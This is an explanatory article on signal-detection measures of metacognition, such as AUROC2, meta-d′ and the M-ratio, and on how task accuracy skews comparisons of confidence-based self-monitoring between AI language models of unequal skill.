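# Comparing the Self-Monitoring of AI Systems of Unequal Skill with Signal-Detection Measures

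## What self-monitoring scores measure and why skill affects them

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own thinking, and self-monitoring is the part that involves knowing when one is right. A quiz contestant shows it by being sure of the answers she gets right and doubtful about the rest. Psychologists measure it by asking people how confident they are after each answer and calculating how closely confidence follows correctness. Most of their tools come from signal detection theory, a branch of statistics that grew out of radar research in the 1940s and that psychologists adopted in the 1950s to study perception.

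Researchers now use the same tools on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, dates the growth of interest to 2023 and describes several methods that adapt signal detection theory to these models. In the laboratory, a psychologist can adjust the task's difficulty until every participant gets about three in four answers right. But on a fixed set of questions, one language model may get 95% right and another 60%, and that difference affects scores on most measures of self-monitoring.

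### The question and the confidence report

Suppose a language model has to classify the sentiment of the sentence "The film never recovers from its first ten minutes" as positive or negative. It answers "negative", then rates its confidence in that answer as 4 on a scale from 1 to 5. Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, ran this experiment on GPT-5 and two other models with 20,000 human-labelled sentences, presenting each sentence in a new conversation. Classifying the sentence is the type 1 task. The confidence rating is the type 2 judgement, which requires the model to tell its own right answers from its wrong ones.

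Skill at the type 1 task needs a measure of its own. Say the test holds 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative sentences, and the model answers "positive" to 900 of the first group and 200 of the second. Its hit rate is 0.90 and its false-alarm rate 0.20. The standard measure of skill, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, namely the point with that proportion of the area to its left. Here z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′ is 2.12. The same two numbers give the criterion, c, which measures response bias:

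c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

It comes to −0.22, and the minus sign means that the model leans towards answering "positive".

*Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* (Maniscalco and Lau, 2014) sets out in full the simple model behind the formulas. Each sentence produces a single number inside the system, the evidence x, on a scale from "clearly negative" to "clearly positive". The evidence is noisy, so x follows a normal (Gaussian) curve centred on +d′/2 across many positive sentences, and a curve of the same width centred on −d′/2 across many negative ones. The distance between the two centres is therefore d′, measured in standard deviations. The system answers "positive" whenever x exceeds its dividing line, c.

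Accuracy alone does not separate d′ from c. With equal numbers of both kinds of sentence, a system with d′ = 2 and its line at the midpoint gets 84% right. Moving the line one unit to the right lowers accuracy to 74%, although the evidence is as good as before. The two formulas recover d′ and c from the counts, so nobody has to find x inside the neural network. They do so only as far as their assumptions hold, and the equal-width assumption most needs checking.

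### Calibration, sensitivity and bias

Confidence can be good or bad in more than one way. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes two imaginary models. Model A reports 90% confidence on every question and gets 90% of them right. Model B gets 80% right, reporting 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong. The last three rows of the table follow from these figures.

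| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 80% |
| Confidence when right | 90% | 95% |
| Confidence when wrong | 90% | 60% |
| Average confidence | 90% | 88% |
| Expected calibration error | 0 | 0.16 |
| AUROC2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the actual share of correct answers. Expected calibration error, the usual score for it in machine learning, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size. Model A is perfect on this score, but its user knows only that one answer in ten is wrong and can't tell which. A user of Model B can discard every answer with confidence below 95% and have no errors left. Metacognitive sensitivity, which Model B has and Model A lacks, is the degree to which confidence separates a system's correct answers from its wrong ones. Cacioli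 objects that expected calibration error wrongly ranks Model A above Model B.

The Brier score is the average squared gap between stated probability and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. It happens to reverse the models' order, at 0.090 for Model A and 0.074 for Model B. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give its standard decomposition as the variance of the outcomes, plus miscalibration, minus resolution, which is how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy. The sum is 0.09 + 0 − 0 for Model A and 0.16 + 0.074 − 0.16 for Model B. The variance term depends only on accuracy and is largest when a system gets half its answers right, so two Brier scores can differ just because one system is better at the task.

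Metacognitive bias is the tendency to report high or low confidence regardless of accuracy. Subtracting 20 points from every report Model B makes would lower its average confidence from 88%, which is somewhat too high, to 68%, which is clearly too low, but its wrong answers would be just as easy to pick out. Servajean and Servajean describe a more extreme case, in which a respondent reports 100% whenever it is right and 99% whenever it is wrong. Its sensitivity is perfect, but anyone who takes the 99% at face value will be badly misled.

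Poor calibration is also easier to fix than poor sensitivity. A developer can often fix calibration by relabelling the scale, so that Model B's "60%" is read as "almost certainly wrong". Relabelling can't help Model A, because its reports are all the same. Li and Steyvers (2025) write in *Beyond Accuracy* that recalibration techniques can often improve calibration, whereas improving sensitivity typically requires changes to a model's architecture or training.

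### AUROC2

The most common measure of metacognitive sensitivity is AUROC2, the area under the type 2 receiver operating characteristic curve. A cutoff divides the confidence scale into high and low ratings; for example, 4 or above might count as high. The type 2 hit rate is the share of correct answers given high confidence, and the type 2 false-alarm rate is the share of wrong answers given high confidence. A five-point scale allows four cutoffs, each of which yields one pair of rates. Plotting hit rate against false-alarm rate and joining the points gives a curve, and AUROC2 is the area under it.

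The same number is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Model A scores 0.50 because every comparison is a tie. Random confidence would also give 0.50. Model B scores 1.00 because the correct answer got higher confidence in every comparison.

Fleming and Lau prefer this area to the simple correlations between confidence and correctness that psychologists used for decades, because a general tendency toward high or low confidence distorts the correlations but in theory does not affect the area. They also reject applying the d′ formula to the type 2 rates. That formula assumes that the evidence behind right answers and the evidence behind wrong answers both follow normal curves of equal width. If the type 1 model is correct, this assumption is false, because the criterion cuts each of the original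 curves into two lopsided pieces.

Some AI studies now separate these quantities. For instance, *Large Language Models Show Metacognitive Sensitivity in Medical Reasoning* (2026) uses AUROC2 as its main measure of sensitivity and reports calibration and average confidence separately. This accounts for bias but not for the effect of skill.

### Why a more skilful system scores higher

A system with no skill (d′ = 0) on a two-choice task gets half its answers right by luck. Because only luck separates the right answers from the wrong ones, the system cannot tell them apart, and its AUROC2 is 0.50 however good its self-monitoring might be on another task. Guggenmos (2021), in *Measuring metacognitive performance*, extends this argument to systems with some skill. A weaker system has to guess more often, and even a perfect self-monitor cannot tell which guesses are right, so AUROC2 falls as skill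 falls.

The size of the effect follows from the two normal curves. An ideal observer is a model decision-maker that bases its confidence on all the evidence behind its answer, without adding noise. Suppose the two kinds of stimulus are equally common and the criterion is at zero, so that the observer is unbiased. The further x is from the criterion, the more likely the answer is to be right, with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d′ × distance)). The observer can therefore use this distance as its confidence.

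Write a for d′/2, φ for the height of the standard normal curve and Φ for the area to the left of a point. The observer is right with probability Φ(a) and wrong with probability Φ(−a). Among right answers, a distance of y has density φ(y − a)/Φ(a); among wrong answers it has density φ(y + a)/Φ(−a). AUROC2 is the probability that a draw from the first distribution exceeds a draw from the second:

AUROC2 = [∫ φ(y + a) Φ(a − y) dy] / [Φ(a) Φ(−a)], with y running from 0 to infinity.

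The last column below comes from numerical integration. The two columns before it illustrate the guessing, and "near the line" means within half a standard deviation of the criterion.

| d′ | Accuracy | Wrong answers per 1,000 | Answers near the line | Share of those that are right | Ideal AUROC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69% | 309 | 34% | 56% | 0.66 |
| 2 | 84% | 159 | 24% | 62% | 0.80 |
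| 3 | 93% | 67 | 14% | 68% | 0.90 |

When d′ = 1, a third of all answers rest on evidence near the decision criterion, and their accuracy is close to chance. When d′ = 3, only one in seven answers rests on evidence in that range, and two-thirds of those are correct.

The same effect appears with a single confidence threshold. Maniscalco and Lau describe an observer with d′ = 2 that reports high confidence whenever the evidence is more than one unit from the criterion. It gives the high rating to 59% of its correct answers and 14% of its wrong ones. Under the same rule, an observer with d′ = 1 gives it to 45% of its correct answers and 22% of its wrong ones. Both observers use all their evidence, but the weaker one's high ratings are less useful for telling correct answers from wrong ones.

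Li and Steyvers convert sensitivity to an area with the formula Φ(d/√2). Their d is the gap between a model's confidence in its right answers and its confidence in its wrong ones, measured on a log-odds scale in standard deviations, and they let it vary independently of accuracy. Putting d′ in place of d is an easy mistake that gives the wrong area. When d′ = 2, the ideal observer's area for telling right answers from wrong ones is 0.80, but the formula returns 0.92, which is the area for telling positive sentences from negative ones.

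Scores still depend on skill when confidence contains noise of its own, as it presumably does in real systems. When Guggenmos simulated observers with a fixed amount of noise in their confidence reports and varied only their skill at the task, AUROC2 still rose with d′. Response bias also affects the scores, since the shape of the type 2 curve depends on c as well as d′, as Fleming and Lau point out. So does applying different standards of confidence to the two answers. In another of Maniscalco and Lau's examples, if the d′ = 2 observer requires much stronger evidence to call a "negative" answer certain than to call a "positive" one certain, its overall type 2 hit rate can drop from 59% to 54% with no change in the false-alarm rate.

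All this makes a raw comparison of AUROC2 between unequal systems close to unreadable. Imagine that one language model has d′ = 1 and scores 0.66, and another has d′ = 3 and scores 0.80. The second looks like the better self-monitor. But the first has extracted everything its evidence allowed, while the second has fallen well short of the 0.90 open to it. (The ceiling is not absolute: a system that picks up further information between answering and rating its confidence can exceed it.)

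Ideally, we would compare systems on metacognitive efficiency, which is their metacognitive sensitivity relative to what their skill would allow. The usual measure is the M-ratio, meta-d′ divided by the system's actual d′. Meta-d′ is the d′ an ideal observer would need to produce the observed relation between confidence and correctness. In theory, an ideal observer has an M-ratio of 1 at any level of skill. It is an open question how well a score corrected for skill ranks the self-monitoring of two AI systems in practice when they differ in accuracy, number of errors and use of the confidence scale.

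People often rely mainly on a model's confidence when deciding whether to accept an answer or check it. Li and Steyvers derive cases in which a less accurate AI with better metacognitive sensitivity helps a person make more correct decisions than a more accurate AI does. If a high self-monitoring score instead reflects the model's skill on easy questions, people may keep trusting its confidence on hard ones, where the model is less accurate and its confidence is less informative.

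## How meta-d′ and the efficiency ratio are computed

Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, introduced meta-d′ because response bias and type 1 skill influenced the measures then in use. In the signal-detection model, d′ and c determine how well an ideal observer's confidence can separate right answers from wrong ones. Their method works backward from the observed separation to find meta-d′, the d′ that would produce that separation in an ideal observer.

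### The table of counts

Imagine a language model that classifies 10,000 positive and 10,000 negative sentences and rates its confidence in each answer as high or low. The procedure needs only the number of times each combination of sentence, answer and rating occurred:

| Sentence | "Negative", high | "Negative", low | "Positive", low | "Positive", high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 5,000 | 3,413 | 1,190 | 397 |
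| Positive | 397 | 1,190 | 3,413 | 5,000 |

A five-point scale would produce 20 counts instead of eight. AUROC2 requires only the confidence and correctness of each answer, but meta-d′ also requires the kind of sentence the model saw, so the standard version works only for tasks with two possible answers. Some experiments use a single rating that runs from "certainly negative" to "certainly positive". CRAN's *Fitting the meta-d’ model*, the guide to a package for the statistics language R, shows how to split such a rating into an answer and a confidence level.

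The answers alone give d′ and c. This model's hit rate is 8,413 in 10,000 and its false-alarm rate is 1,587 in 10,000, so d′ is 2.00 and c is 0. Psychologists often include the confidence ratings too, treating "positive, high confidence" as a stricter kind of "positive", because this gives them several pairs of rates. Maniscalco and Lau advise against this when the aim is to measure self-monitoring. The extra pairs depend partly on how well confidence follows correctness, so using them would mix self-monitoring into the estimate of type 1 skill, which is supposed to correct the measure of self-monitoring.

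### Fixing the criterion

The imaginary ideal observer needs its own dividing line, called meta-c. Its value could be fitted freely, but Maniscalco and Lau base it on the system's actual response bias, which leaves meta-d′ as the only free parameter describing sensitivity. They considered three ways to do this.

Suppose a system with d′ = 3 and c = 1 answers "positive" to 69% of positive sentences, and the ideal observer's d′ is only 1. If c stays at 1, the line falls past the centre of the observer's positive curve, and the observer calls just 31% of positive sentences "positive". Keeping the ratio of the two curves' heights at the line, β = e^(c × d′), moves the line to 3, and the observer then calls fewer than 1% of them "positive". Keeping the relative criterion, c/d′, at one third puts the line at 0.33 and raises the share to 57%.

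Maniscalco and Lau chose the relative criterion because it cuts the two curves at a similar place relative to their centres. They call it "arguably" the best of the three, but in the default output of the R package on CRAN, meta-c equals c. For a system with d′ = 2, c = 0.5 and meta-d′ = 1, Maniscalco and Lau's rule puts meta-c at 0.25, while the package's rule puts it at 0.5. The two rules agree when c is 0 or the M-ratio is 1. Otherwise they can produce different scores from the same counts, so anyone comparing biased systems should use the same rule for all of them.

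### The likelihood

The remaining step is to find the meta-d′ and the confidence criteria that make the observed ratings most probable. Write μ for the centre of the ideal observer's evidence, which is +meta-d′/2 for a positive sentence and −meta-d′/2 for a negative one. Each confidence rating covers a stretch of the evidence scale between a lower and an upper boundary. For an answer of "positive", the probability of a given rating is

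P(rating | sentence, "positive") = [Φ(upper − μ) − Φ(lower − μ)] / [1 − Φ(meta-c − μ)]

For an answer of "positive", the interval for the lowest rating starts at meta-c, and the interval for the highest has no upper limit. For an answer of "negative", the intervals lie below meta-c, and the denominator is Φ(meta-c − μ).

After the observer answers "positive", its evidence follows a truncated Gaussian. The evidence must lie above meta-c, so we remove the part of the curve below that point and rescale the rest to have an area of 1. The probability of each rating is the area under the rescaled curve over the range of evidence assigned to that rating.

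Multiplying these probabilities together, once for every answer in the data, gives the likelihood. Programs work with its logarithm:

log L = Σ (number of times the combination occurred) × log P(rating | sentence, answer)

The sum runs over every combination of sentence, answer and rating, and treats the answers as independent. A computer then adjusts meta-d′ and the boundaries until log L is as high as possible, while keeping meta-c/meta-d′ equal to c/d′ and the boundaries in order. On a five-point scale, it adjusts nine numbers (meta-d′ and four boundaries on each side) to match 16 independent proportions, so the fit is usually approximate.

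Each probability is conditional on the sentence and the answer, so the model is fitted only to how the ratings were spread within the right answers and within the wrong ones, not to how often the system was right. Skill therefore enters the M-ratio through d′ and the fixed criterion, while meta-d′ is estimated from the ratings.

The boundaries for "positive" answers can also differ from those for "negative" answers. The observer described earlier, with d′ = 2, had an overall type 2 hit rate that fell from 59% to 54% because it required more evidence before calling a "negative" answer certain. Its meta-d′ stays at 2 because the fit attributes the whole difference to where its boundaries are placed. Maniscalco and Lau accept that one could reasonably count this as poorer self-monitoring instead. Maniscalco's web page for the fitting programs, *Type 2 signal detection theory analysis using meta-d'*,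 also supplies code for the best possible overall type 2 curve, which would show the loss.

### A worked fit

In the table above, the language model gave high confidence to 59% of its correct answers (5,000 of 8,413) and 25% of its wrong ones (397 of 1,587). The ideal observer described earlier, with the same d′ of 2 and confidence criteria one unit either side of the midpoint, gave high confidence to 59% and 14%, respectively. The model matched this observer on correct answers but too often gave high confidence to wrong ones.

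Since c is 0, meta-c is 0 as well, and since the table is symmetrical, both confidence criteria lie at the same distance, k, from the midpoint. With only two unknowns and two percentages to match, the fit is exact:

Φ(meta-d′/2 − k) / Φ(meta-d′/2) = 0.594

Φ(−meta-d′/2 − k) / Φ(−meta-d′/2) = 0.250

The solution is meta-d′ = 1.46 and k = 0.84. As a check, with these values the first line becomes Φ(−0.11)/Φ(0.73) = 0.456/0.767, and the second becomes Φ(−1.57)/Φ(−0.73) = 0.0582/0.2327. The M-ratio is 1.46/2 = 0.73.

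Other values of meta-d′ fit worse, even with the best confidence criterion for each:

| Meta-d′ tried | Best k | Correct answers rated high | Wrong answers rated high | Log-likelihood below the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.76 | 57% | 34% | about 70 |
| 1.46 | 0.84 | 59% | 25% | 0 |
| 2.00 | 0.95 | 62% | 16% | about 100 |

With 20,000 answers the data rule out both alternatives decisively. A few hundred answers would leave much more room for doubt.

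The fitted criterion of 0.84 describes the imaginary observer and does not estimate the language model's own threshold. A simulation by Maniscalco and Lau shows the difference. Their simulated observer had a d′ of 2 and a four-point confidence scale with boundaries at 0.5, 1 and 1.5. It based its confidence on a copy of the evidence behind its answer, with added noise that had a standard deviation of 1. After 10 million simulated trials, the fit returned a meta-d′ of 1.07 and boundaries at 0.51, 0.77 and 1.06. The fit reproduced the simulated ratings closely, even though the fitted model adds no noise to confidence.

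### Dividing or subtracting

Meta-d′ and d′ are both measured in standard deviations of the evidence, so we can compare them directly. Maniscalco and Lau call meta-d′ on its own "absolute" sensitivity and its relation to d′ "relative" sensitivity. Absolute sensitivity is more useful if you only need to know how far to rely on a system's ratings, but comparing self-monitoring between systems of unequal skill requires relative sensitivity.

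The M-ratio divides meta-d′ by d′, while an alternative, M-diff, subtracts d′ from meta-d′. In the worked example, M-diff is −0.54. The choice of measure can change how systems rank. If one system has d′ = 1 and meta-d′ = 0.5, and another has d′ = 3 and meta-d′ = 2.5, they tie on M-diff at −0.5, but their M-ratios are 0.50 and 0.83.

Dividing meta-d′ by d′ makes sense if confidence loses a fixed share of the evidence, while subtracting d′ from meta-d′ makes sense if it loses a fixed amount. Signal detection theory doesn't determine which to use, because it predicts only the ideal observer's scores, a ratio of 1 and a difference of 0. The two measures diverge when a system falls short of the ideal, as happens in nearly all real comparisons.

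Fleming and Lau give a practical reason to subtract d′ from meta-d′ instead of dividing by it. The ratio can take extreme values when d′ is small. An error of 0.2 in meta-d′ shifts the M-ratio by 0.1 if d′ is 2, but by 1.0 if d′ is 0.2. The same error shifts the difference, M-diff, by 0.2 in both cases.

Guggenmos has a more serious objection to M-diff. Systems that choose their confidence ratings at random have a meta-d′ of about 0, so M-diff is about −1 for a system with d′ = 1 and about −3 for a system with d′ = 3. The stronger system scores much worse, even though both completely lack self-monitoring. The M-ratio is 0 for both, as it should be. M-diff also fell as skill rose in Guggenmos's simulations with less extreme noise and in a large collection of human data, and he concluded that researchers should not use it to measure metacognitive efficiency. That seems right for comparing systems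 of unequal skill, though the M-ratio is not fully independent of skill either.

Fleming and Lau suggest taking the logarithm of the ratio to reduce the influence of extreme values. On a log scale, M-ratios of 0.5 and 2 are equally far from 1. But negative numbers have no logarithm, and the M-ratio is negative whenever meta-d′ is. This happens when confidence tends to be higher on wrong answers than on right ones. Even among people with at least 400 trials each, Guggenmos found that 2.4% had negative ratios. He had to raise every ratio below 0.1 to 0.1 before taking logs, and the resulting distribution had a long lower tail.

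### Reading values above and below 1

Researchers usually interpret the M-ratio as the share of available information that a system uses when rating its confidence. Servajean and Servajean take a value of 1 to mean that a language model used all of this information, and a lower value to mean that it used only a fraction. For Fleming and Lau, an M-ratio of 0.7 would mean that 30% of the evidence behind the decision was lost before the confidence judgement.

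Values above 1 would then mean that confidence drew on information that the answer did not. Fleming (2017), in *HMeta-d*, lists hunches, further processing of the stimulus and knowledge of other influences on one's performance as possible sources. A language model that reasons about its answer before rating it might gain information through further processing. However, *Overlapping yet dissociable contributions of superiority illusion features to Ponzo illusion strength*, a study of visual illusions and self-assessment, calls such values "superefficiency" and describes them as not well understood.

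The calculation alone does not justify interpreting meta-d′ as a measure of information. Maniscalco and Lau call meta-d′ "descriptive but not explanatory", since different mechanisms can produce the same value. In their noisy-observer example, using only the noisier copy of the evidence to classify the stimuli would give a d′ of 2/√2, or 1.41, which is 71% of the original, but the M-ratio was 0.54. So even when noise is what lowers the M-ratio, the ratio is not simply the share of the evidence that remains.

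A low ratio can also occur when no evidence has been lost. Fleming and Lau warn that meta-d′ cannot distinguish noise in the evidence from a confidence criterion that moves from trial to trial. In the worked example, suppose the language model's confidence uses all its evidence with no added noise, but its threshold for "high" is 0.45 on a random half of the answers and 1.55 on the other half. It will give high confidence to 59% of its correct answers and 25% of its wrong ones. These figures match the table, so the M-ratio is again 0.73. Both mechanisms harm a user in the same way, but a developer would want to fix them differently, because an unsteady threshold calls for more consistent use of the scale.

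The standard formulas assume that both evidence curves have the same width, and the ratio can also move away from 1 when they don't. Maniscalco and Lau simulated an observer for whom one kind of stimulus produced evidence about 1.4 times as spread out as the other. Its confidence came directly from the evidence behind its answer, without added noise. The standard formulas gave a d′ of 1.7 and a meta-d′ of 1.47, for an M-ratio of 0.86. Fitting the two answers separately gave a meta-d′ of 1.05 for one and 2.40 for the other, for M-ratios of 0.62 and 1.41. The observer looked inefficient on one answer and superefficient on the other only because the model wrongly assumed equal widths.

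Estimating the two widths from the confidence ratings and correcting for them is unreliable, because unequal self-monitoring affects the ratings in almost the same way as unequal widths. In another simulation, the curves had equal widths, but confidence was noiseless for one answer and very noisy for the other. A model with unequal widths and no confidence noise still matched the main pattern in the data. Maniscalco once distributed a program that made this correction by default, but now recommends assuming equal widths unless there is independent evidence about them. Such evidence can come from changing how common each stimulus is, or how heavily each kind of error is penalized, and measuring how the hit and false-alarm rates change together. This looks feasible for language models, since the three that Servajean and Servajean tested shifted their criterion when a prompt described one of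 the two answers as risky.

### Pooling several systems in one model

The fitting procedure described so far handles one person or AI system at a time and returns a single best value. Fleming's Bayesian version returns a range as well as an estimate. It starts from a prior, a distribution of how plausible each value is before the data come in, and uses the data to update it to a posterior, the corresponding distribution afterwards. In the R package guide's example, 1,000 simulated trials with a true M-ratio of 0.37 gave an estimate of 0.38 and a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.67.

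Fleming's Bayesian model can also use a table of counts with empty cells as it stands. Such cells can occur because a skilled system may never give its highest rating to a wrong "positive" answer. The usual remedy in maximum-likelihood fitting is to add a small number, such as 0.25, to every cell, which can distort the estimate when there are few trials.

What makes the model hierarchical is a further assumption, that the people in a study form a group. Each person's log M-ratio comes from a normal distribution with a shared mean and a shared spread:

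log(M-ratio of person i) ~ Normal(group mean, group spread)

The program estimates the group's mean and spread along with each person's values. Someone with few trials or erratic ratings has an uncertain M-ratio, so the model pulls it towards the group mean. Each person's confidence criteria also come from a group distribution. Fleming used the method to compare 7 patients who had damage to the front of the brain with 19 healthy people. As a group, the patients had lower metacognitive efficiency on a visual task, and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

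By default, the program calculates each person's d′ and c separately before this pooling, using the standard formulas, and treats them as known, though users can choose to estimate d′ within the model. The default keeps the method close to Maniscalco and Lau's, but uncertainty about d′ and c does not widen the interval around the M-ratio. The paper is less clear about the ideal observer's criterion. In his general account, Fleming says that the model typically sets it to the observed c, but his equations for fitting one person hold c/d′ fixed. For biased systems, it is worth checking which rule the program applies.

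A shared distribution makes sense for people recruited from one population, about whom we know nothing individually before testing. It is much harder to defend for three or four language models from different developers, which may differ in architecture, training and how they produce a confidence rating, and which nobody drew at random from a population of models. So few models also provide little information about the group's spread, so the prior has more influence on how strongly the estimates are pulled together. Fleming's prior for the group mean is centred on an M-ratio of 1, and he checked that it covered 167 estimates from people doing perceptual tasks in his laboratory. The prior is broad, with about two-thirds of its weight between 0.37 and 2.7, but no one designed it for language models.

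Pooling can also treat unequal systems unequally. Suppose the group mean is an M-ratio of 0.9 and the group spread is 0.2 on the log scale. Two models each have an M-ratio of 0.50 when fitted separately. The weaker one made many errors, so its log ratio has a standard error of only 0.1. The stronger one made few, and its standard error is 0.4. Weighting each model's own estimate against the group in the usual way moves the weaker model to 0.56 and the stronger one to 0.80. The stronger model now appears to be the better self-monitor, and the entire difference comes from the shortage of errors to judge it by. (Had both started above the group mean, the pull would have hurt the stronger model instead.)

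In Guggenmos's analysis of human data, the hierarchical M-ratio fell more steeply than the ordinary M-ratio as d′ increased, which is some reason to take this seriously. Fleming also warns against entering individual estimates from a hierarchical fit into a standard significance test, because the shared model makes them depend on one another.

For a handful of AI models, separate Bayesian fits avoid most of these problems. They still give an interval for each M-ratio and handle empty cells, and one model's errors cannot affect another's score. However, a model with few errors will have a wide interval. Hierarchical pooling is easier to justify when the units are alike, such as twenty rewordings of the same prompt given to one model. Even then, the priors need to be chosen carefully. The R package's default priors are flat, and its guide warns that users are likely to run into fitting errors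 unless they replace them with mildly informative ones.

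## How far the corrected score still depends on accuracy

If the M-ratio corrected fully for skill, two systems with equally good self-monitoring would get the same ratio whatever their d′. In theory, this is certain only for ideal observers, whose ratio is always 1, and for systems that pick their ratings at random, whose ratio is always 0. People and language models mostly fall in between, where the ratio can rise or fall with skill even when the quality of self-monitoring stays the same.

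### Simulated observers with constant noise

In Guggenmos's simulations with constant confidence noise, each observer computes the probability p that its answer is right. Its justified confidence is 2 × (p − 0.5), which runs from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty. The observer's reported rating is drawn at random from a Beta distribution, which covers the range from 0 to 1 and peaks at the justified confidence. A noise parameter controls the distribution's width. At the lowest noise level the observer reports exactly its justified confidence, and at the highest its ratings are random. Guggenmos simulated 1,000 observers with 10,000 trials each for every combination of six noise levels and 100 skill levels.

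M-diff fell as d′ rose, and it fell faster when the noise was greater. The M-ratio was much more stable, but at intermediate noise settings it dropped towards zero as d′ approached zero, and it declined slightly once d′ passed about 2. Changing the number of trials did not change this pattern, so small samples do not explain it. Other noise distributions produced much the same curve, and so did capping extreme ratios or taking their logarithm.

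The formula for justified confidence suggests a reason for the drop near chance. Evidence one standard deviation from the dividing line justifies a confidence of 0.76 if d′ is 2, but only 0.24 if d′ is 0.5. A weak observer's justified confidence rarely leaves the bottom of the scale, so noise of a given size obscures its small variation. A strong observer has a milder version of this problem at the top of the scale. When d′ is 3, evidence one and two standard deviations from the line justifies confidences of 0.91 and 0.995, so noise easily hides the difference between good and excellent evidence. This probably explains the slight decline.

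### The model of confidence behind the ratio

Guggenmos's result depends on his assumption that the noise is constant on the scale of the report. Other assumptions are just as reasonable. Rausch, Hellmann and Zehetleitner (2023), in *Measures of metacognitive efficiency across cognitive models of decision confidence*, simulated several generative models of confidence, which specify how a system turns evidence into an answer and a rating. The M-ratio was unaffected by skill, response bias and the placement of the confidence criteria under only one of these models.

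That model is the independent truncated Gaussian model. The system draws its evidence x and answers "positive" or "negative" as usual. It then ignores x and draws a new value, y, from a normal curve centred on +meta-d′/2 or −meta-d′/2, depending on the stimulus. The curve is truncated so that y falls on the side of the line that agrees with the answer already given. The system then compares y with its confidence criteria to choose a rating.

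These are the same truncated curves that appear in the likelihood for meta-d′, so the fitted model matches the process that produced the data, and the fit recovers the right meta-d′ at any level of skill. But the model is an odd description of how anyone forms a confidence judgement. Strong evidence for an answer doesn't raise confidence in it unless the second draw is also strong, and the second draw can never reveal a mistake.

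Other models change one or more of these steps. In some, the second draw can contradict the answer. Others keep the original evidence but, when computing confidence, add noise, evidence that arrives after the answer, or a separate impression of how clearly the stimulus could be seen. One model described in *A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) leaves the evidence unchanged but varies the confidence criteria from trial to trial.

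Rausch and colleagues tested five alternatives to the truncated Gaussian, and under each one the M-ratio depended on skill, response bias or confidence criteria in some settings. When they ran the simulations with parameter values fitted to human data, the correlation between the M-ratio and skill ranged from negligible to very large, depending on the model and the values. The size of the problem therefore depends on which model is true. In each of 13 perception experiments, at least one other model fitted the human ratings better than the truncated Gaussian did, and the best model differed between tasks.

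A small calculation shows how much can turn on such details. Imagine three observers that rate their confidence as high or low. All three add noise to their confidence, and in all three the amount of noise stays constant as d′ rises from 0.5 to 3. They differ in why d′ rises and where the noise enters:

- *Easier stimuli.* The two kinds of stimulus move further apart while the noise in the evidence stays the same. Confidence uses a copy of the evidence with extra noise of one standard deviation, and the rating is high when the copy lies more than one standard deviation beyond the line.
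- *Sharper evidence.* The stimuli stay where they are and the noise in the evidence shrinks. The extra confidence noise and the threshold keep their absolute size, which matches the previous case when d′ is 2.
- *Noisy report.* Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 enters after the observer has worked out its justified confidence on the scale from 0 to 1. The rating is high when the result exceeds 0.5.

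The M-ratios below come from numerical integration, followed by the same exact fit as in the worked example with two ratings.

| d′ | Easier stimuli | Sharper evidence | Noisy report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.73 |

With easier stimuli the ratio barely changes, as a corrected score should. With sharper evidence it falls by more than half, because confidence noise of a fixed size matters more as the noise in the evidence shrinks. With a noisy report it rises by about three-quarters and then levels off. A researcher who saw only the ratios would conclude that self-monitoring had stayed the same in the first case, worsened sharply in the second and improved in the third.

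### What human data show

Guggenmos looked for the same dependence in the Confidence Database, a public repository that held 145 data sets with confidence ratings when he used it. Its two-choice studies covered 6,912 people, but his analysis of skill kept only the 1,757 who had at least 400 trials and a d′ above 0.5. He calculated d′ from one half of each person's trials and the efficiency score from the other half. The split matters because d′ is part of both efficiency scores. If the same trials were used for both calculations, a d′ inflated by chance would also lower the person's M-ratio, creating a spurious negative correlation.

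For each extra unit of d′, M-diff fell by 0.17 and the M-ratio by 0.08. These slopes are in different units, so they can't be compared directly. M-diff equals (M-ratio − 1) × d′, so if everybody had an M-ratio of 0.8, which is about the median in this collection, M-diff would fall by 0.20 per unit of d′. The slope of −0.17 is roughly what a constant M-ratio would produce, so it is evidence against M-diff as a correction for accuracy but little evidence about the M-ratio.

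The M-ratio's own slope is small, but it can produce a gap large enough to decide many comparisons. Between systems with d′ values of 1 and 3, it implies a gap of 0.16 in favour of the weaker one, with a range of about 0.04 to 0.28 given the slope's standard error of 0.03. Taking logarithms appeared to remove the problem, with a slope of 0.01. However, when Guggenmos pooled people across studies, the rank correlation between the log ratio and d′ was slightly negative, at −0.07, and he thought it too early to call the log ratio independent of skill.

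A correlation across people leaves open whether skilled people really are less efficient self-monitors. Rahnev avoided this problem by comparing easy and hard trials done by the same people. His assessment covers 17 measures and six large data sets, and three of the data sets suited this question. In one, 20 people each did 2,800 trials at three levels of difficulty. In the other two, 466 and 484 people each did 210 trials, which he divided into an easier and a harder half.

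Rahnev expressed the effect of difficulty as Cohen's d, which divides the average change by a standard deviation. A value of 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. A positive value means the score was higher on easier trials.

| Measure | Average effect of easier trials (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|
| meta-d′ | 2.47 |
| AUROC2 | 2.29 |
| M-diff | −0.58 |
| M-ratio | −0.18 |

Dividing by d′ removed most of the dependence but slightly overcorrected, and subtracting d′ overcorrected much more. Rahnev also built ratio versions of four other measures. Together with the M-ratio, these gave 15 comparisons of easy and hard trials across the three data sets. Scores were lower on the easier trials in all 15 comparisons, and nine of the differences were statistically significant.

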